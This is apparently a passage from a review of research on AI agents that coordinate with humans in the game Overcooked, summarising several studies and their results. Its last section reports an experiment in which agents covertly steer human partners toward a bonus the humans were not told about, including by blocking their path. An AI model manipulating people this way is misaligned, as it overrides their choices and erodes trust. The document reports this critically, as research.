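*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) in effect reports the experiment proposed in the 2019 paper. The researchers trained self-play agents on a stream of generated kitchens. The generator keeps only the walls of one of the five original layouts, then places onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, making sure the players can reach at least one of each. It also varies the players' starting positions and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens, and the researchers excluded the original five.

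Each agent trained for 3 billion timesteps. Its network had a memory of the game so far, which could let it adjust to a partner during play. Without this memory, training across many kitchens failed.

The researchers first tried the idea on a game that seems to demand a convention. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must enter different green squares, which are equally far away. Ordinary self-play agents settle on who goes up and who goes down, and fail when a partner from another training run has settled on the opposite convention. Agents that had trained with the players and squares in random positions scored 0.931 in cross-play on the original arrangement, which they had never seen. A partner that always responded correctly would have scored 0.955.

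The researchers recruited 80 people to play Overcooked, 40 on Counter Circuit and 40 on Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-timestep games with every type of agent, in random order, and rated each one afterwards. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents trained on the test kitchen itself. They also outscored agents trained by fictitious co-play, which uses a population of self-play partners at different stages of learning (*p* < .001).

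They scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play that makes the training partner's moves partly random and adds a network that predicts the partner's actions. E3T had an advantage because it had trained on the test kitchens. Its success lends some support to the 2019 study's alternative hypothesis, because its training partner was erratic and its training used no human data, though the prediction network may explain part of that success.

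People nevertheless preferred the agents trained on many kitchens, rating them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. They also collided with these agents least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the same flexibility lowers scores, since an agent that goes along with a person's poor plan shares in the poor result. The study shows that training on varied kitchens makes self-play agents work better with people. It had no human-aware agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether this training closes the whole gap found in 2019.

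The agents' movements suggest why training on varied kitchens helped. In Counter Circuit, one ordinary self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to play together. Both seemed to visit at most one pot, much like the 2019 agents in Asymmetric Advantages. An agent trained on many kitchens spent time near both pots and could work with either self-play agent. It had wider experience and was also less tied to one convention, so its success doesn't show whether unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions caused the failure. Training on varied kitchens doesn't reliably prevent conventions either. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way still split between clockwise and anticlockwise on Coordination Ring.

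The kitchens were also less arbitrary than those proposed in 2019, because they all reused the walls of a test layout. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, revised after the cross-environment work appeared, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) retrained Jha's agents and tested them on 32 layouts with different floor plans. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games, even though each was playing with its own copy. The layouts were hard for other methods too, and the best of those averaged only about one soup per game. Still, much of what the agents had learned about sharing a kitchen seems to have depended on the five floor plans they had practised in.

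## Whether agents need human data to work with people

Carroll and colleagues concluded that designers should account for real human behaviour while training an agent. They recommended methods that use models of people, improve those models, or include them in a population of training partners. When CHAI announced the work, it said that modelling humans is important and that even a naive model helps a lot.

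The experiment supports the claim that a crude human model worked better than self-play or a population of three. The paper's introduction makes a broader prediction, that collaboration will require methods that explicitly account for human behaviour. This is harder to establish, because someone may still find a method that works without doing so. Researchers have a reason to look for one, since recording people is slow and expensive and can raise privacy concerns.

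### Adapting to anyone

A commenter on Shah's post about the paper suggested that a good agent might not need to learn about humans at all, and could instead adapt to whoever it was playing with. The commenter's reasoning was that a powerful enough agent could start by considering every possible partner, giving more weight to simpler ones, and would make only a limited number of mistakes before it settled on a good description of its actual partner.

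Shah replied that an agent coordinates less well the more kinds of partner it has to be ready for. Suppose two players must say the same word, "heads" or "tails", without consulting each other. A player who knows that the other is human can probably manage it, but has no hope of doing so with an arbitrary agent.

A little arithmetic shows why. If the partner says "heads" with probability *q* and the agent with probability *r*, they match with probability

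*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose an agent and a person each say "heads" or "tails", and the agent's goal is to match the person. If the agent knows that people say "heads" 90% of the time, it should always say "heads", and it will match 90% of the time. If it doesn't know how often people say "heads" and says it with probability *r*, its chance of matching could be as low as the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*, so no strategy can guarantee more than a 50% chance.

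However, the players in this example get only one try. In a kitchen, an agent can watch its partner for hundreds of timesteps, and it can back up if it goes the wrong way round a counter. Broad preparation hurts performance less when a partner's habits show early and mistakes are easy to undo.

Shah also pointed out that an agent that adapts to a person is still learning about humans, but during play rather than beforehand. The commenter agreed but said that an agent that meets people only during play doesn't have to form a general idea of what a human is, or to distinguish a person from their phone and car. That may not matter for making soup, but it would matter for an agent that has to work out what people value.

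### Fictitious Co-Play

Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a practical three-step method for training an adaptable agent without human data. Shah commented on a draft of the DeepMind paper and later featured it among the highlights of his Alignment Newsletter.

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed. They never meet, so they can settle on different conventions.
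2. Keep three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before any training, one from when it earned about half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game. The partners can no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The new agent's network has a memory of the game so far, which lets it respond differently to different partners.

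The weak partners were essential. With the proxy human, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the researchers left out the two earlier checkpoints of each separately trained agent, leaving 32 experts as training partners. With an untrained partner, the same change reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of separately trained agents mattered much less. Training with only four of them, which made 12 partners of mixed ability, still gave an average of 8.4 with the proxy human, compared with 4.7 for the 32 experts.

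One likely reason is that people in the team's user study spent most of the game standing still. Expert self-play partners rarely do this, so an agent trained only with them gets little practice at working around someone who isn't moving. This fits the view that unfamiliar situations caused much of the trouble in the 2019 study, although training with weak partners may also teach an agent not to assume its partner is an expert.

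In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and layouts, earning ten cents per soup. Pairs with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than pairs with any other agent, including the human-aware agent (*p* < .001 for each comparison). The human-aware agent also beat the self-play agent (*p* < .001), which replicates the central comparison of the 2019 study with new people and new code. The statistical analysis was sounder than in the 2019 study because it accounted for differences between participants.

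People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the human-aware one as well, but only just significantly (*p* = .047).

The human-aware agent also no longer scored significantly higher than an agent from a population trained together, as it had in 2019, though people still preferred the human-aware agent. The new population had 32 members instead of three, and Strouse and colleagues suspect that the earlier one was too small to stay varied.

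Several other differences make it risky to compare the two studies' results directly. The DeepMind team rebuilt the game, slowed it from about 6.7 timesteps a second to five, used a different learning algorithm, and trained one agent for all five layouts instead of one for each. Its agents saw the kitchen from their own position, which can help them generalise.

The human-aware agent also had less human data to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per layout and divided them between the training model and the proxy human, whereas the 2019 team had 12 to 17 games of about the same length. Strouse's team noticed no difference in how well their human models performed, but their human-aware agent strongly preferred one cooking pot, while the 2019 version had used both. Their experiment compares training with 96 varied partners to training with a single imitation learned from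 two or three games per layout, so better human data might have narrowed the gap.

The Fictitious Co-Play project still used some human data. The agent never trained on it, but the researchers used a proxy human, built from recorded games, to compare versions of the method and to choose a population of 32. A team without recordings would have needed another way to make those choices.

### Partners who want something else

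Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool tries to maximise the game's score, with varying success. Strouse and colleagues warned that their method might produce poor partners for people who had other aims. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where this happens. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so every self-play agent learns to make onion soup. When a person prefers tomatoes, the Fictitious Co-Play agent puts onions into the same pot and spoils the soup.

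Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give each training partner a hidden reward of its own. The reward is a weighted sum of events,

*R*<sub>*w*</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>φ<sub>*m*</sub>,

where each φ records whether something happened, such as a player picking up a tomato, and the weights are random. One partner may love tomatoes and another may dislike carrying plates. The researchers train each of these partners alongside an agent that wants the real score, discard near-duplicates, and add some ordinary score-seeking partners. The final agent then trains with the whole pool.

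The researchers prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing. This guarantee is weak, because a reward that is always zero makes every way of playing equally good. The method's success depends on whether random weights on a hand-picked list of events produce the habits people really have.

With a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 16. The gains with 60 volunteers were smaller and depended on the kitchen. In the two simplest kitchens, all the methods did about equally well. The new agent was clearly better in Counter Circuit, and in a kitchen with three pots and several recipes it scored 383, against 317 for Fictitious Co-Play. The study did not test a human-aware agent with the volunteers. The new agent's training method replaces data about people with a guess about how they differ, and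 the guess seems to help most when a kitchen lets people act on their preferences.

### Combining simulated partners with human games

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, compared human data with simulated partners more directly and proposed a way to use both. Their method trains a generative model on recorded games played by people or artificial agents. An encoder compresses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers that represent a style of play, and a decoder uses these numbers to predict what a player with that style would do next. New sets of numbers produce new partners, including ones whose style lies between those in the recordings, and the final agent plays with a different partner in each training game.

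If some human games are available, the researchers encode them, find the average style, and draw new partners from around that point. They also use the games to adjust the model. The final agent then gets the variety of a large simulated population but practices with the partners that most resemble people.

Eighty people played with the agents on Counter Circuit and on a harder version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, where soups can contain onions or tomatoes and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores, using "direct" for final agents trained with the original partners and "model" for those trained with partners from the generative model. The direct entry for human games is the human-aware agent.

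| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: model | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Mixed-play pool | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy pool and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The maximum-entropy pool is a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another. The mixed-play pool comes from the earlier work on diverse conventions.

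In Liang and colleagues' study, the human-aware agent beat Fictitious Co-Play on both layouts, the reverse of DeepMind's result. Their pool had only eight self-play agents instead of 32. The smaller pool probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because DeepMind's own agent lost only about a seventh of its deliveries with the proxy human when its pool shrank to eight. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on how well each team builds each agent, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either result alone.

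The results depended on the layout. On Counter Circuit, the maximum-entropy pool prepared an agent much better than the human games did. On the harder layout, the human-aware agent beat every agent that had trained directly with a simulated pool, even though its human model was built from just 38 short games. The mixed-play pool did worst there because none of its partners ever used tomatoes. This roughly fits Shah's heads-or-tails argument. As the number of possible strategies grows, a simulated pool covers less of what people might do, or more of the agent's practice goes to things they never do, and even a few recordings of people help narrow the range of strategies.

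Yet the generative model raised the maximum-entropy pool's score on the harder layout to 88 without any human data, slightly above the human-aware agent's 85. Adding human games produced a combined agent that scored 91 on Counter Circuit and 93 on the harder layout, the highest scores on both. These were gains of 10 and 5 points over the same method without human data, but the 5-point gain was only slightly larger than its standard error. The combined agent's lead over the plain human-aware agent on the harder layout was not statistically significant either (*p* = .43).

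Human data therefore seems useful but not necessary. Agents trained without it can match the 2019 method, and adding a small amount seems to improve an agent already trained with varied partners. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar combination, with human models as part of a population.

### Varying the partners and the kitchens

Most researchers have kept trying to create better training partners without human data. For example, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise partners for entering randomly chosen situations, so that the partners have to find other ways of doing the task.

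In 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Almost all of them vary the partners and keep the kitchen the same. Jha and colleagues had earlier varied the kitchens instead, but did not get good results when they varied both.

Zhang and colleagues made the combination work. They trained six self-play agents on generated kitchens, kept an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, and trained a final agent with these 18 partners across many kitchens. The final agent also had to predict the kitchen's state one timestep later. Doing this well requires anticipating the partner's move, so the task pushes the agent to learn how partners behave. Without the prediction task, agents from separate training runs did clearly worse together.

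Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. This agent had the highest average score on both layouts, although it had never trained on either and four of the others had. The agents it outscored included one that had trained on varied kitchens alone. People rated it the most adaptable of the six.

The agent learned only from artificial partners, but it predicted people's movements better than chance. Its internal estimate of a partner's skill also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had. This suggests that an agent can learn some of what human recordings teach, such as how a beginner differs from an expert, by watching artificial agents learn. Recordings had seemed the obvious fix in 2019, when self-play policies predicted human play poorly.

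None of the six agents had trained on human data. Zhang and colleagues left out both the human-aware agent and Liang's combined agent, so their study ranks methods that don't use human data but doesn't show how the best of them would compare with an agent trained on it.

### Using human data to influence people

An agent that has learned how people behave can also learn how to change what they do. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this entirely from recordings of people playing together. Anca Dragan was also an author of the 2019 paper.

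In one test, soups were worth double if the human delivered them. In another, they were worth double if they contained only tomatoes. The agent had learned to pursue the bonus, but nobody told the human. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the new agent averaged 220 points in the first test, about 50% more than teams using the next best method, and 165 in the second, about double what other teams scored. The methods it beat included Fictitious Co-Play. Only ten people took part, so the exact margins are uncertain.

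In the first test, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this trick. The recordings did show people putting plates down, sometimes by mistake, and people picking up nearby plates. The learning algorithm estimates how much reward tends to follow each situation. It assigned a higher value to having a plate near the partner because deliveries followed, so the agent learned to put one there.

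A second version of the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. When the partner headed for the onions, the agent stood in the way, and when the partner turned to tomatoes, the agent went back to work. This agent did no better than the others with a scripted partner that always took onions, which suggests that it scored higher with people because it changed what they did.

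Hong and colleagues call such influence a double-edged sword, since an agent with the wrong objective can steer people towards worse choices. Carroll, who did not work on the study, told Science News Explores that blocking someone's path may be fine in a video game, but an AI that blocked access to other places or to information could be dangerous, even if it was trying to help. He added that people still have no good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might accept an AI arguing for a strategy but "not forcing me to do it if I don't want to".
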